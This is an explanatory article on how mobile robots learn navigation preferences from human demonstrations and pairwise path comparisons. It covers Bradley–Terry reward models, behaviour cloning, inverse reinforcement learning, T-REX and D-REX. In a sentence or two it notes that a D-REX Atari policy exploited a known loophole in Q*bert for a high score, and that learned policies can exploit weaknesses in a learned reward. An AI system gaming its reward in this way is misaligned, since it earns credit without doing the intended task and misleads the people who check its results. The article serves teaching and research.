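# Learning robot navigation from human demonstrations and pairwise path comparisons

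## What a navigation robot learns from people

Robot navigation is the problem of driving a mobile robot to a chosen goal without hitting anything. In hospitals, shops and homes, the robot shares the floor with people, who also care how close it comes, how fast it moves and on which side it passes. Engineers can try to write these preferences as formulas, or they can have the robot learn them from people, who either show it how to drive or watch two of its paths and say which is better.

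Suppose a robot has to reach a goal 8 metres away, and a person is standing halfway along the straight line to it. The robot can pass half a metre from the person on a path about 8 metres long, or 2 metres from them on a path about 9 metres long. It can pass on the person's left or right, and keep its speed or slow down. All of these options get the robot to the goal without touching the person, but the person would probably prefer some of them to others.

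### Why arriving safely does not settle the path

de Heuvel, Sethuraman and Bennewitz (2024), in *Demonstration-Enhanced Adaptive Multi-Objective Robot Navigation*, trained a simulated robot in almost exactly this scene, and their set-up supplies the vocabulary. The state is what the robot has to go on at a given moment: here the position of the goal, the position of the person and 30 distance readings from a laser scanner. An action is one driving command, a forward speed of up to 0.5 metres per second together with a turning rate, and the robot issues five of them a second. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions that results (a path, when only its shape matters). A policy is the rule that maps each state to the next action.

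Reinforcement learning finds a policy by trial and error. After every action the robot receives a number, the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the policy so that the rewards add up to more. Their sum over a trajectory is the return. Designers often shrink later rewards with a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, so that

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 1, a point earned at the end of the run counts as much as a point earned now. With γ = 0.99 and five actions a second, a point earned ten seconds from now counts for about 0.6 of a point.

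The simplest version of De Heuvel and colleagues' reward gives the robot 125 points per metre of progress towards the goal and deducts 1,000 points for a collision. (Their printed formula reverses the sign of the progress term, which would reward the robot for retreating; this is evidently a mistake.) The two paths both start 8 metres from the goal and end at it, so each earns 8 × 125 = 1,000 points with no penalty. Any points the robot loses by moving away from the goal, it regains by covering the same distance back. Because the returns are equal, training with this reward doesn't favour either path.

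Discounting breaks the tie in favour of the close pass because earlier rewards are worth more, not because it takes the bystander into account. At full speed the close pass takes 80 steps and the wide one 90. If progress is even along the way, γ = 0.99 gives about 691 points for the close pass and 661 for the wide one. de Heuvel and colleagues set γ = 1 to avoid this bias towards short paths. Even so, a policy they trained on progress and collisions alone kept similar minimum distances from the person (0.64 metres) and the obstacles (0.72 metres).

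### The trouble with writing comfort down

An obvious remedy is to add a penalty for closeness. *Learning Social Robot Navigation By Sensing Human Legs* (2026) has one that applies at every step the robot spends inside a person's comfort radius:

penalty per step = α × (1 − distance ÷ comfort radius) × (1 + speed ÷ reference speed)

Here α sets the overall weight, and the speed factor makes the penalty for a fast intrusion larger than for a slow one. With a comfort radius of 1.2 metres, a robot that passes a person at 0.6 metres and at the reference speed incurs a penalty of α × 0.5 × 2 = α per step. At half that speed the penalty falls to 0.75α per step, but the robot needs twice as many steps to get past, so the total penalty is 1.5 times as large. Taken alone, the term therefore favours passing quickly, the opposite of what the speed factor is meant to do. A designer could easily miss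 this effect when reading the formula, though the paper's other terms, including a reward for yielding to someone who crosses the robot's path, may well correct it.

Richer formulas have more numbers to set. In *Towards Socially Compliant Navigation in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Proxemics-Based Reward Modeling*, Soualhi, Saraydaryan and Matignon (2026) argue that avoiding collisions is necessary but not enough. They surround each simulated pedestrian with four overlapping zones, each with a radius, a spread and a weight, which makes twelve numbers before the weight of the term as a whole. No human rated any of the runs, but with one of their two navigation methods, in a scenario where pedestrians cross a circle, the zones raised the average closest approach from 0.48 to 0.65 metres and the success rate from 83% to 87%. When they raised the overall weight too far, success fell because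 the robot stopped using narrow gaps that it could have fitted through. Round zones worked better than zones aligned with each pedestrian's direction of walking. They attribute this to the smoother training signal, so the finding is more about the learning algorithm than about pedestrians.

Asking people directly does not give the designer a definite passing distance either. In *The effect of robot speed on comfortable passing distances*, Neggers, Cuijpers and colleagues (2022) had 32 people walk past a humanoid robot and rate their comfort from 1 to 7. The ratings rose gradually, from 4.1 at 50 centimetres to about 6.7 at 110, with no clear point at which the distance became acceptable. Requiring a rating of 6 would set the distance at 80 centimetres between centres, but the researchers call that threshold arbitrary. In a second experiment, with an industrial robot, comfort generally fell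 as the robot moved faster, and it was lower when the robot overtook people than when it met them head on. The review *Bridging Requirements, Planning, and Evaluation* adds unnatural movement and startling people to the factors that matter.

Someone then has to balance all these weights against one another. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, asked 11 reinforcement-learning practitioners to tune eight reward weights for a simulated lunar lander. The five who worked without the researchers' alignment score changed the weights about 50 times on average, and landers trained with their final weights landed on the pad in only 20% of runs. This was a very small group, and the task was not robot navigation, but *HumAIN* (2026) describes the same need for heavy tuning in hand-written navigation rules. Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *SPLC*,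 add that a robot whose reward steers it round one pedestrian may fail to anticipate the flow of a crowd.

### What demonstrations and comparisons reveal

People who cannot write a formula for good navigation can often still drive the robot past somebody, or point to the better of two passes. A demonstration is a trajectory that a person drives or draws to show the robot what to do. A single run past a bystander shows the side, the clearance, the speed and where the robot should start to turn. It does not show why the person chose that path, or how bad the alternatives would have been. A demonstrator who passed on the left at one metre may have wanted that much clearance, preferred the left, or been avoiding a table. Behaviour cloning copies the demonstrator's action in each recorded state without inferring the reasons for it or how bad the alternatives were. Inverse reinforcement learning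 tries to infer both by looking for a reward function that explains the demonstrated behaviour.

A comparison is a person's judgement that one of two trajectories is better, and the pair is called a query. A comparison carries far less information than a demonstration, and it doesn't show whether both paths are bad. But it takes little skill or effort to give. A bystander can tell that the wide pass felt better without knowing how to steer a robot. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes a method built for tasks where people can recognise good behaviour but not necessarily demonstrate it. The contractors in that study took three to five seconds to answer an average query.

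Chen and colleagues generate their "preference" labels by rule, without asking people. A segment without a collision beats a segment with one, and otherwise the segment that makes more progress towards the goal wins. Time spent too near pedestrians shifts the label slightly but cannot reverse it. In the passing scene, the rule therefore favours the close pass, a judgement that a bystander might have corrected.

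Neither demonstrations nor path comparisons can identify a single reward function, however many one collects. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) explain in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that two reward functions can produce exactly the same expert behaviour, in which case no number of demonstrations will distinguish them. Likewise, comparisons cannot distinguish two reward functions that produce the same preferences over trajectories. This ambiguity is harmless as long as every candidate reward function leads to the same driving. The limited data of a real project leaves more ambiguity. For example, a reward for keeping left and a reward for keeping a metre away from people may favour the same path past one person but different paths in the next corridor.

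### From choices to a reward: the Bradley–Terry model

Learning a reward from comparisons requires an assumption about how people choose, and people are not consistent. In *The Impact of VR and 2D Interfaces on Human Feedback*, de Heuvel, Marta and colleagues (2025) showed 31 participants the same pairs of robot paths in virtual reality and in two kinds of video. Between any two of these displays, participants picked the same path only 67 to 69% of the time on average, compared with 50% by chance. The usual assumption is therefore that a person picks each path with some probability.

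The Bradley–Terry model gives each option a positive strength, and the chance that A beats B is A's share of their combined strength. It is common, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets out, to write each strength as the exponential of a score, which can then be any number, positive or negative. For the score, Christiano and colleagues used the undiscounted return of a stretch of trajectory:

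P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) ÷ [exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))]

R is the return according to a reward model, a function (usually a neural network) that training fits to the human data.

Suppose the reward model gives the wide pass a return of 3 and the close pass a return of 2. Since exp(3) is 20.1 and exp(2) is 7.4, the model predicts a 20.1 ÷ (20.1 + 7.4) = 73% chance that the person will choose the wide pass. The loss for this prediction is −ln P, where P is the probability the model gave the person's actual choice. If the person chose the wide pass, the loss is −ln 0.73 = 0.31. If they chose the close pass, it is −ln 0.27 = 1.31. Training adjusts the reward model to reduce the total loss over all comparisons, and choices to which the model gave a low probability have the largest effect on the adjustment.

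The prediction depends only on the difference between the two returns. Adding 10 to both makes them 13 and 12, but the prediction stays at 73% because both exponentials grow by the same factor. Doubling both returns to 6 and 4 raises the prediction to 88%, because the difference grows from 1 to 2. Chess ratings work the same way, with the difference between two players' ratings used to predict the winner.

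So comparisons don't determine the zero point of the reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) point out in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that a constant added to the reward of every step cancels between two clips of equal length, but can reverse the best policy in a task that ends on arrival. If the reward is −1 per step, the best policy heads for the goal. Adding 2 to every step fits the comparisons equally well, but each step now earns a point, so the best policy stays away from the goal and keeps collecting.

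### The order of work

Researchers first collect data. In their virtual-reality study, de Heuvel and colleagues collected 2,325 judgements on pairs of paths, where both paths in a pair had the same start and goal. Researchers then infer a reward by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to comparisons, by inverse reinforcement learning from demonstrations, or by a method such as D-REX, which makes its own rankings by adding noise to a cloned policy. They should check the reward before training a robot on it. Christiano and colleagues held back some of their comparisons to test how well the reward model predicted choices it had not been trained on.

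The learned reward, or human-derived objective, then has to be balanced against engineered objectives, which are terms a designer writes, such as progress to the goal and the collision penalty. Comparisons do not reliably supply these terms. The virtual-reality study removed every path with a collision before showing the pairs, so participants could not indicate how bad a crash is. It then used reinforcement learning to train a policy on a weighted mixture of the learned reward (0.2) and the navigation reward (0.8). Training can also require more comparisons. Christiano and colleagues kept collecting them while the policy trained, and found that this stopped it from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward.

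The last stage, testing the trained robot with people, is easy to leave out. The virtual-reality study evaluated its final policies on path length, clearance, collisions and similar measures over 1,000 simulated runs, but participants were not asked whether the robot now drove as they had wanted.

Some methods adjust the policy directly instead of learning a reward first. Behaviour cloning does this with demonstrations, and it can also be done with comparisons. *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) analyses a policy that holds one log-probability for each possible path and fits these values to ranked pairs of paths. Skipping the reward-learning stage means the engineer has no learned reward to inspect before the robot starts to drive.

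## Collecting demonstrations and imitating them

Demonstrations can come from a person driving the robot, recordings of people walking, or a path someone draws for the robot to follow. All of them differ in some way from what the robot should do, and a learning algorithm will copy those differences too.

### Driving, watching and drawing

Karnan, Nair and colleagues (2022), in *Socially CompliAnt Navigation Dataset (SCAND)*, recorded four people using joysticks to drive two robots, the wheeled Jackal and the four-legged Spot, around a university campus in Austin, Texas. The 138 trajectories cover 8.7 hours and 25 miles on pavements, roads and lawns and inside buildings, all at busy times. Each trajectory includes the joystick commands, laser scans, camera images and the robot's own motion. The researchers also tagged the situations the robots encountered, using a list of twelve. They tagged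 moving with the flow of pedestrians 74 times and crossing a street 34 times, but overtaking only 14 times and blind corners 6 times.

Joystick driving adds a delay. If a driver moves the stick 0.3 seconds after noticing a pedestrian, the Spot, at its top recorded speed of 1.6 metres per second, travels about half a metre in that time. A policy that copies the recording learns to turn as late as the driver did, even if its sensors could have detected the pedestrian sooner. Karnan and colleagues do not report the size of this delay. Their drivers also walked about two metres behind the robot, so pedestrians could see that someone was supervising it. The recordings also contain local habits, such as keeping right and overtaking on the left. In some of them the Spot climbs stairs, which the Jackal cannot do.

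Drivers differ even on the same road. The researchers trained a classifier to distinguish two of the drivers using ten seconds of data, and it was right 74% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They conclude that there is more than one considerate way to drive. However, the test used only sixteen trajectories, and the classifier may have picked up other differences between the runs.

Demonstrations can also be collected without a robot, by recording pedestrians. *Sample Efficient Social Navigation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Baghi and Dudek, 2021) used overhead footage of 1,149 people walking across a campus and along a pavement. The footage gives positions but no driving commands, so there are no actions to clone. Pedestrians can sidestep, whereas a robot with two driven wheels has to turn before it can move sideways. They also walk close to their friends, so the distances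 they keep are a poor guide to how a robot should treat strangers. In simulation, the trained robot entered other people's personal space less often than the real pedestrians did, possibly because it was not walking in a group.

A walking demonstrator can carry a camera instead, but then it is usually much higher than the robot's camera. Karnan (2024), in *Aligning Robot Navigation Behaviors with Human Intentions and Preferences*, found that this mismatch made an earlier imitation method fail in simulation, while a reward designed to tolerate the mismatch still worked.

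In *Learning Personalized Human-Aware Robot Navigation Using Virtual Reality Demonstrations* (de Heuvel, Corral and colleagues, 2022), participants drew paths instead. Wearing a virtual-reality headset, they stood in a simulated room, pointed a handheld controller at the floor and traced the path the robot should take, using a trigger to set its speed. Software smoothed the line and calculated the driving commands needed to follow it, five per second. For example, at 0.25 metres per second the robot covers 5 centimetres between commands, so if the line bends by 3 degrees over that distance, the robot has to turn at 15 degrees per second. The robot then drove the path, and the participant could keep it or draw it again. Each of the 24 participants spent about 20 minutes drawing three to five paths for each of eight arrangements.

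Drawing a path takes no driving skill and avoids the joystick delay, but it fixes the robot's whole path in advance. In a follow-up by de Heuvel, Corral and colleagues (2022), *Learning Depth Vision-Based Personalized Robot Navigation From Dynamic Demonstrations in Virtual Reality*, the demonstrator walks around while the robot drives the drawn path. Because the path is fixed, the robot never adapts to the walker in these recordings, although the walker can adapt to the robot.

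### Behaviour cloning and its drift

In behaviour cloning, training adjusts the policy π to reduce the squared difference between its action and the demonstrator's, summed over all recorded pairs of state sᵢ and action aᵢ:

loss = Σ ‖π(sᵢ) − aᵢ‖²

Suppose the demonstrator drove at 0.25 metres per second while turning at 0.30 radians per second, and the policy outputs 0.20 and 0.10 for the same state. The loss for this pair is 0.05² + 0.20² = 0.0425. Nearly all of it comes from the turning error, partly because the two numbers have different units. De Heuvel and colleagues therefore rescale the actions before training.

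Squared error causes trouble when demonstrators disagree. If half of them turn left at 0.5 radians per second to avoid a person and the other half turn right at the same rate, the policy with the lowest loss doesn't turn at all and drives into the person.

Karnan and colleagues used behaviour cloning to train a network to imitate the SCAND drivers. It predicts the next ten metres of path and the next 20 joystick commands from inputs that include two seconds of laser scans and the route suggested by a standard planner. The researchers compared each predicted path with the driver's path using the Hausdorff distance, the largest distance from a point on either path to the nearest point on the other. The average was 1.25 for the standard planner and 0.26 for the network. Both were given the driver's position ten metres further along the path, so the test compared path shape rather than choice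 of route. In short live trials, fourteen participants also rated the cloned policy above the planner.

When a cloned policy drives, its own actions determine which states it reaches, so small errors can accumulate. This is the best-known weakness of cloning, and the path test can't detect it because every prediction starts from a state that a human driver reached. If the policy turns 0.1 degrees too far at every command and covers 5 centimetres between commands, after 4 metres it will be 8 degrees off course and 28 centimetres to one side of the path. After 8 metres it will be 1.1 metres to the side, four times as far. A human driver would notice and steer back. But careful drivers rarely stray that far, so the data contain few examples of steering back, and the policy's errors are likely to grow as it reaches states less like those in the data.

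More data help only if they show the robot correcting its mistakes. De Heuvel and colleagues made 15 extra copies of each drawn path by moving the robot's starting point forward by up to 5 centimetres. The robot ran the same commands from each new start, so none of the copies shows a correction.

### Combining cloning with reinforcement learning

Each participant drew only a few dozen paths, which left most of the room uncovered. Reinforcement learning could fill the gaps, but on its own it would tend to find the shortest path, so de Heuvel and colleagues combined it with the demonstrations. They used TD3, an algorithm that trains the policy alongside two "critics", networks that estimate the return from taking a given action in a given state. TD3 uses the lower of the two estimates because critics tend to overestimate.

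Each update uses 64 steps from the robot's own driving and 64 from the demonstrations. The critics learn from all 128. The policy then moves in a direction that combines two gradients:

λ_RL × (gradient of estimated return) − λ_BC × (gradient of cloning loss)

Only the demonstrations count towards the cloning loss. The weights λ_RL and λ_BC started at 3.3 and 6.7, and the researchers set both to 5 a little under halfway through training.

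The reward is −5 for a collision, −2.5 for running out of time and +5 for reaching the goal. The +5 applies only in the demonstration data, so the robot gets no reward for reaching the goal in its own driving. If every arrival earned +5, discounting would again favour the close pass. Rewarding only demonstrated arrivals makes the critics assign high values to states along the drawn paths, which encourages the policy to join those paths.

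Training took 4 million simulated steps for each person and each room, or about nine days of continuous driving. One participant wanted the robot to follow the wall and another wanted a smooth curve within sight, and each participant's trained policy matched their preference. When one participant had drawn paths both in front of and behind their position, the policy mostly chose one side. Participants rated the trained policies above two conventional planners.

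It is less clear that the policies learned to respond to the person. When the researchers moved the goal to a random place in the room, the robot first followed its usual route and turned towards the goal only when it was close. The follow-up study, which used a depth camera, provides more direct evidence. With person detection switched off, the robot's paths past somebody on a couch hardly changed. In another scene, the robot still took the demonstrated detour in some runs after the researchers had removed both the person and the furniture, although users presumably want such a detour only when they are there. The researchers suggest that the policy's behaviour depended on the layout of the room.

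### Inferring a reward with maximum entropy

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to recover the reason for the arc. Much of the work in navigation builds on Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In its basic form, the designer first chooses features, which are quantities that might matter to the demonstrator. Take two of them: the length of the path in metres, and closeness, defined here as how many metres inside a 2-metre circle around the person the robot comes. In the scene with the bystander, the close pass has length 8 and closeness 1.5, and the wide pass has length 9 and closeness 0. The reward is a weighted sum:

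R(path) = θ₁ × length + θ₂ × closeness

The method then assumes that the demonstrator is more likely to choose paths with higher rewards:

P(path) = exp(R(path)) ÷ Z

Z is the sum of exp(R) over every path the robot could have taken. If there are only two possible paths, the Bradley–Terry formula gives each path's probability. Of the many distributions that match the demonstrations' average length and closeness, this one has the highest entropy, meaning that it spreads probability as evenly as those averages allow. *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) calls it the most "non-committal" choice.

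Training adjusts the weights to make the demonstrations as probable as possible. The logarithm of a path's probability is R − ln Z. When a weight changes, R changes in proportion to the path's own feature, and ln Z changes in proportion to the average feature the model expects. For each weight, therefore,

gradient = average feature in the demonstrations − average feature the model expects

Suppose only the close and wide passes are possible, and eight of ten demonstrations take the wide one. The demonstrations average 8.8 metres for length and 0.3 for closeness. With both weights at zero, the model gives each path a 50% chance, so the expected averages are 8.5 metres and 0.75. The gradient is +0.3 for length and −0.45 for closeness. Adding it to the weights raises the predicted chance of a wide pass to 73% and moves the expected averages to about 8.73 metres and 0.41. The remaining gradient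 is smaller and points in the same direction. Training stops when the predicted chance of a wide pass reaches 80%, with weights of about 0.43 for length and −0.64 for closeness.

### Why many rewards fit the same demonstrations

These weights fit the demonstrations perfectly, but the first one, oddly, rewards the robot for driving further. Every wide pass in this data is also a long one. To predict the wide pass 80% of the time, its reward only has to exceed that of the close pass by 1.39, and many pairs of weights produce that difference. For example, −0.5 for length and −1.26 for closeness fit equally well and describe someone who dislikes both detours and crowding. The two sets of weights lead to different choices once the person leaves. Given an 8-metre and a 9-metre path through an empty room, a robot using the first set picks the longer path 61% of the time, and one using the second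 set picks it 38% of the time.

Maximum entropy determines how probable each path is, but not which of these weights to use, so designers can add a rule for choosing them. The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, an introductory article, describes two early rules: prefer rewards that clearly separate the demonstrated behaviour from the alternatives, and prefer small rewards. If "small" means the lowest sum of absolute weights, the second rule gives 0 for length and −0.92 for closeness in the example. Nothing in the demonstrations supports this choice over the others, although it looks sensible. A few demonstrations in an empty room would be better evidence, because path length varies there while closeness stays at zero.

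A real robot also has far too many possible paths to compute Z by adding them up directly. On a small grid, an algorithm can calculate the expected features step by step, and elsewhere researchers estimate them from sampled paths. Moving pedestrians add another difficulty, because a demonstrator choosing a path can't know what people will do later. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain a version that accounts for this and describe it as the most popular formulation.

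### From pedestrian tracks to counterfactual paths

Baghi and Dudek summarise earlier work on navigation. Kretzschmar and colleagues (2016) used maximum entropy to jointly model the paths of the robot and everyone around it. This captures how people make room for one another but becomes impractical with a few dozen people. Also in 2016, Kim and Pineau fitted a weighted sum of features for a robotic wheelchair, using a Bayesian method that infers a probability distribution over rewards.

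Baghi and Dudek replaced the weighted sum with a neural network and focused on making training faster. An earlier method had to drive the simulated robot many times before each update to the reward. Their method reused stored driving data to estimate Z, which cut training from 28.4 hours to 7.2. The resulting policy also reached its goal without a collision more often in two sets of pedestrian recordings that it had not trained on. In these simulations, the other pedestrians followed their recorded tracks and could not react to the robot.

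Zhang, Sikchi and colleagues (2025), in *CRESTE*, tackled the ambiguity itself. Their wheeled robot drives outdoors without a detailed map. One network turns camera images and laser measurements into an overhead map of features, and a second gives each cell of the map a reward. They trained the reward network in three phases:

1. They fitted it to three hours of human driving.
2. They planned paths with the fitted reward and looked for places where these strayed far from the human's path. For each one, software generated about ten alternatives with the same start and end by bending the human's path to either side. A person then marked the unacceptable ones, such as a path that leaves a crossing. These are the counterfactuals.
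3. They retrained the reward on the demonstrations and the counterfactuals together.

The last two phases can be repeated. Writing J for the return under the learned reward, the retraining maximises

J(demonstration) − [α × J(counterfactual) + (1 − α) × J(current policy)]

With α = 0, this is ordinary learning from demonstrations. Zhang and colleagues used α = 0.5, which makes the gradient for a weighted sum of features equal to the demonstrated features minus the average of the policy's features and the counterfactual's. In the example above, marking a pointless detour through an empty room as unacceptable would provide the missing evidence and push the weight on length down.

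The researchers annotated only 3% of their training data in this way. In two places that the robot had trained on, the counterfactuals cut the average number of human interventions per 100 metres from 7.7 to 2.3. In three new places, they cut it from 7.2 to 1.5. The paper reports this second reduction as 69%, but its figures give 79%. The researchers ran each of these tests only twice. On a new route of 1.9 kilometres, the robot needed one intervention, while the best competing method needed 48 and ran out of time.

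Most of this success is with kerbs, grass and crossings. The learned reward uses sensor data from a single moment, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge in an earlier version of the paper that this limits the robot when it must negotiate a path with pedestrians. The designer also still has to balance the learned reward against progress to the goal by hand.

### When imitation is enough

Cloning is a reasonable first choice when somebody has recorded hours of driving and the robot will have the same body and sensors as the demonstrator and drive in the same kind of place. It is safer with a conventional planner to fall back on. Karnan's dissertation combines the two, and participants generally preferred the combination to either one alone. Before approving a cloned policy, the engineer should let it drive and check whether it strays further from the demonstrated path on longer runs, even if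 its error on recorded states is low.

The hybrid method suits a robot that serves one person in a few known rooms, where that person will draw some paths and a simulator can supply the rest of the training experience. A useful test is to remove the person from the scene and see whether the robot still makes the detour. If it does, it has learned to associate the detour with the room rather than with the person. The method also fixes the balance between imitation and the other goals during training, so a user who changes their mind needs a new policy. *Learning Personalized and Human-Aware Robot Navigation* (de Heuvel, 2026) uses multi-objective reinforcement learning to let users adjust the balance after training.

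Inferring a reward is worthwhile when the recordings contain no usable actions, as with pedestrians, or when the robot has to apply a preference in places where the demonstrated path makes no sense. Engineers can also inspect the inferred reward and weigh it against hand-designed objectives. However, the demonstrations have to vary the relevant features separately, or someone has to mark bad alternatives. If every demonstration shows the same trade-off in the same corridor, the inferred weights will be largely arbitrary, and cloning will do as well with less work.

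## Inferring a reward from unranked demonstrations with D-REX

Careful demonstrators rarely drive badly, so their recordings seldom show a robot what to avoid. Zhang and colleagues added examples of bad driving by using paths that a person had marked as unacceptable. Disturbance-based Reward Extrapolation (D-REX) generates such examples automatically. It trains a policy to imitate the demonstrations, mixes random commands into the policy's driving, and assumes that runs with more random commands are worse. It then uses the Bradley–Terry model to learn a reward from this ranking, as it would from human comparisons.

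### T-REX and its human rankings

D-REX builds on Trajectory-ranked Reward Extrapolation (T-REX). *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) introduced T-REX for people who know what they want but cannot demonstrate it well. Someone ranks the demonstrations from worst to best, and T-REX then trains a reward model to give higher-ranked demonstrations higher returns, using the same Bradley–Terry loss as for human comparisons of paths.

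A handful of demonstrations gives few pairs, so Brown and colleagues cut the demonstrations into shorter pieces. In most of their Atari video game experiments, twelve demonstrations gave 66 pairs, from which they cut 6,000 pairs of pieces. They ranked the pieces in each pair in the same order as the demonstrations they came from. Some of these rankings are wrong, because a poor demonstration can contain a good stretch, but occasional errors matter less among thousands of pairs.

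Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward under which the demonstrations are close to optimal. A ranking shows how behaviour improves, so the reward model can give its highest scores to runs better than any demonstration. T-REX policies outscored the best demonstration in seven of eight Atari games.

Most of these experiments ranked the demonstrations by true game score. When the researchers instead paid online workers to compare videos of the demonstrations, the majority answers agreed with the true score on 63 to 88% of pairs, depending on the game. The resulting policies still outscored the demonstrator in five of the eight games. In a separate test with a simulated hopping robot, performance held up until about 15% of the pairs were wrong. T-REX therefore tolerates some ranking errors, but the workers had to give six answers per pair, and someone who has drawn five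 equally careful paths for a robot has no basis for ranking them.

### Making a ranking out of noise

Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, replaced the human rankings with noise. D-REX has five steps:

1. Clone the demonstrations. The researchers used one run of 1,000 steps for each simulated robot and ten runs for each Atari game.
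2. Run the clone at several noise levels. At noise level ε, each action is random with probability ε and otherwise comes from the clone. For the simulated robots, the researchers used 20 levels from 0 to 0.95, with five runs at each.
3. Rank every run above every run with more noise, and leave runs at the same level unranked. The 100 runs give 4,750 ranked pairs.
4. Fit a reward model to these pairs with the T-REX loss, again using short pieces of each run.
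5. Train a new policy on this reward with reinforcement learning.

Even a little noise visibly affects a mobile robot's motion. If a robot receives five commands a second and can turn at up to 180 degrees per second, each random command lasts 0.2 seconds and turns it by up to 36 degrees, or 18 on average. At ε = 0.2, about one command a second is random, so the robot repeatedly veers off its path and steers back. If the robot will share the floor with people, this step should be run in a simulator.

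The ranking is informative because noise changes some features of a run more than others. If noisier runs come closer to people, the reward model learns to give closeness a low reward. If the distance to the wall is about the same at every noise level, it doesn't help predict the ranking, and the reward model will tend to ignore it even if it mattered to the demonstrator.

Small differences in reward per step are enough to produce a confident prediction. Suppose the model gives 0.90 per step to a 50-step piece of a clean run and 0.86 per step to an equally long piece of a noisy run. The returns are 45 and 43, and the predicted chance that the clean piece ranks higher is 88%.

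### Early results in games and simulated robots

In these 2019 experiments, D-REX policies outscored the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks. The hopping robot scored 2,072 against 1,168 for the best demonstration, and HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, scored 973 against 188. In the Atari game Beam Rider the score more than tripled, from 2,216 to 7,220, while in Seaquest it rose by only 11%. The demonstrations came from partly trained programs rather than people, and each D-REX score is from the best of three training runs.

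A high score did not always mean that the reward model had learned the goal of the game. In Q\*bert, the policy scored 22,544 against 850 by exploiting a known loophole. In Pong, it averaged −9.5, below the demonstrations' average of 3.7. Seaquest provides better evidence of a meaningful reward, despite the small gain. Of the frames Brown and colleagues examined, the one with the lowest reward came just before an enemy hit the player's submarine.

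### What the theory guarantees

The D-REX paper also gives a condition under which a learned reward is sure to produce better behaviour than the demonstrations. It assumes that the learned reward is a weighted sum of features, with weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1. Write J for the average discounted return under the true reward. The trained policy beats the demonstrations if

J(best policy) − J(demonstrations) > d + 2e ÷ (1 − γ)

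Here e is the largest error of the learned reward in any state, and d is the largest difference between the trained policy and the best policy in the discounted total of any single feature. Suppose every feature lies between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, so that a policy can collect at most about 100 points. With e = 0.01 and d = 3, the right-hand side is 5, and the trained policy is sure to beat any demonstrator who scores more than 5 points below the best policy. With e = 0.1, the threshold rises to 23 points.

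The condition is easiest to meet when the demonstrator is bad. Nobody can check it in a real project, because both sides depend on the true reward. In practice, it implies that with a good training algorithm, the main task is to reduce the error in the learned reward. Rankings help because each correct ranking rules out some rewards.

In the scene with the bystander, for example, the wide pass has length 9 and closeness 0, and the close pass has length 8 and closeness 1.5. If the wide pass is better, the weights must satisfy θ₁ − 1.5 × θ₂ > 0. On a graph with θ₁ on one axis and θ₂ on the other, the boundary of this condition is a straight line through the origin, so the ranking rules out half of all possible weights. If each further ranking halves what remains, then removing x% of the ambiguity takes

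k = log₂(1 ÷ (1 − x/100))

rankings. For x = 99, k is log₂ 100, or about 6.6, so seven rankings are enough.

The number seven is small, but it depends on the strong assumptions that the rankings are correct under the true reward and are a random sample of all possible pairs of trajectories. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that such sampling is infeasible and propose noise as a practical substitute. But pairs made with noise are far from a random sample, because they all compare versions of the same clone.

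Suppose noise makes every run both longer and closer to the person. A clean run has length 9 and closeness 0, a noisier one 10 and 0.5, and a very noisy one 11 and 1. All three pairs give the same condition, −θ₁ − 0.5 × θ₂ > 0, so thousands of pairs like these remove no more ambiguity than one. Weights of −1 for length and +1.5 for closeness satisfy the condition and rank the three runs correctly, with returns of −9, −9.25 and −9.5. Yet they give the close pass a return of −5.75, so a robot trained on them would pass close to the person.

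Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, make the related criticism that the theory behind T-REX and D-REX guarantees better performance but not recovery of the rewards that make the best policy optimal. They also construct datasets on which any reward from such a ranking method misjudges the best policy by at least a fixed amount, while their own method can make the error as small as desired. Their method needs someone to supply an upper limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best policy, and it keeps only the rewards consistent with all the limits. They tested it on grid worlds and language models rather than robots.

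### A robot that circles the person

De Heuvel and colleagues used D-REX for a different purpose. They wanted a reward for driving in a demonstrated style, which they could then weigh against keeping a distance and arriving quickly. Demonstrations of a style have no natural ranking because they are all equally good examples, so the researchers used noise to create one.

A single scripted pattern replaces demonstrations from a user. The robot drives straight at the person, turns left 1 metre away and circles the person clockwise at that distance. Once it is between the person and the goal, it turns left again and drives to the goal. With the goal 8 metres away and the person halfway, this path is 3 + π + 3, or about 9.1 metres long. The pattern is a good test because it conflicts with the other two style objectives, one of which favours shorter paths and the other of which penalises the robot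 for coming within 2 metres of the person.

The pattern depends only on where the person and the goal are. To turn it into training data, the researchers ran it 1,000 times among randomly placed obstacles and recorded only the runs without a collision. The clone drove better when trained on more of these runs. However, they all show the same preference, and none shows how to adapt the circle when an obstacle blocks it.

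The researchers then ran the clone at noise levels from 0 to 0.2, a much narrower range than in the original experiments. The narrower range probably suits learning a driving style. Very noisy runs barely resemble driving to a goal, so a reward model can tell them from clean runs without learning anything about the circle. At low noise, the runs stay close enough to the circle that its shape matters when the model compares them.

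The reward model takes a state and an action and gives a score R̂ between 0 and 1. The researchers rescaled this score to a penalty:

demonstration reward = 10 × (R̂ − 1)

A step that matches the demonstrated style perfectly receives no penalty, and the worst possible step loses 10 points. The formula printed in the paper, −10 × (R̂ − 1), has the opposite sign and would give the robot up to 10 points per step for ignoring the demonstration. The text describes the term as a penalty between −10 and 0, so the printed sign is evidently a mistake.

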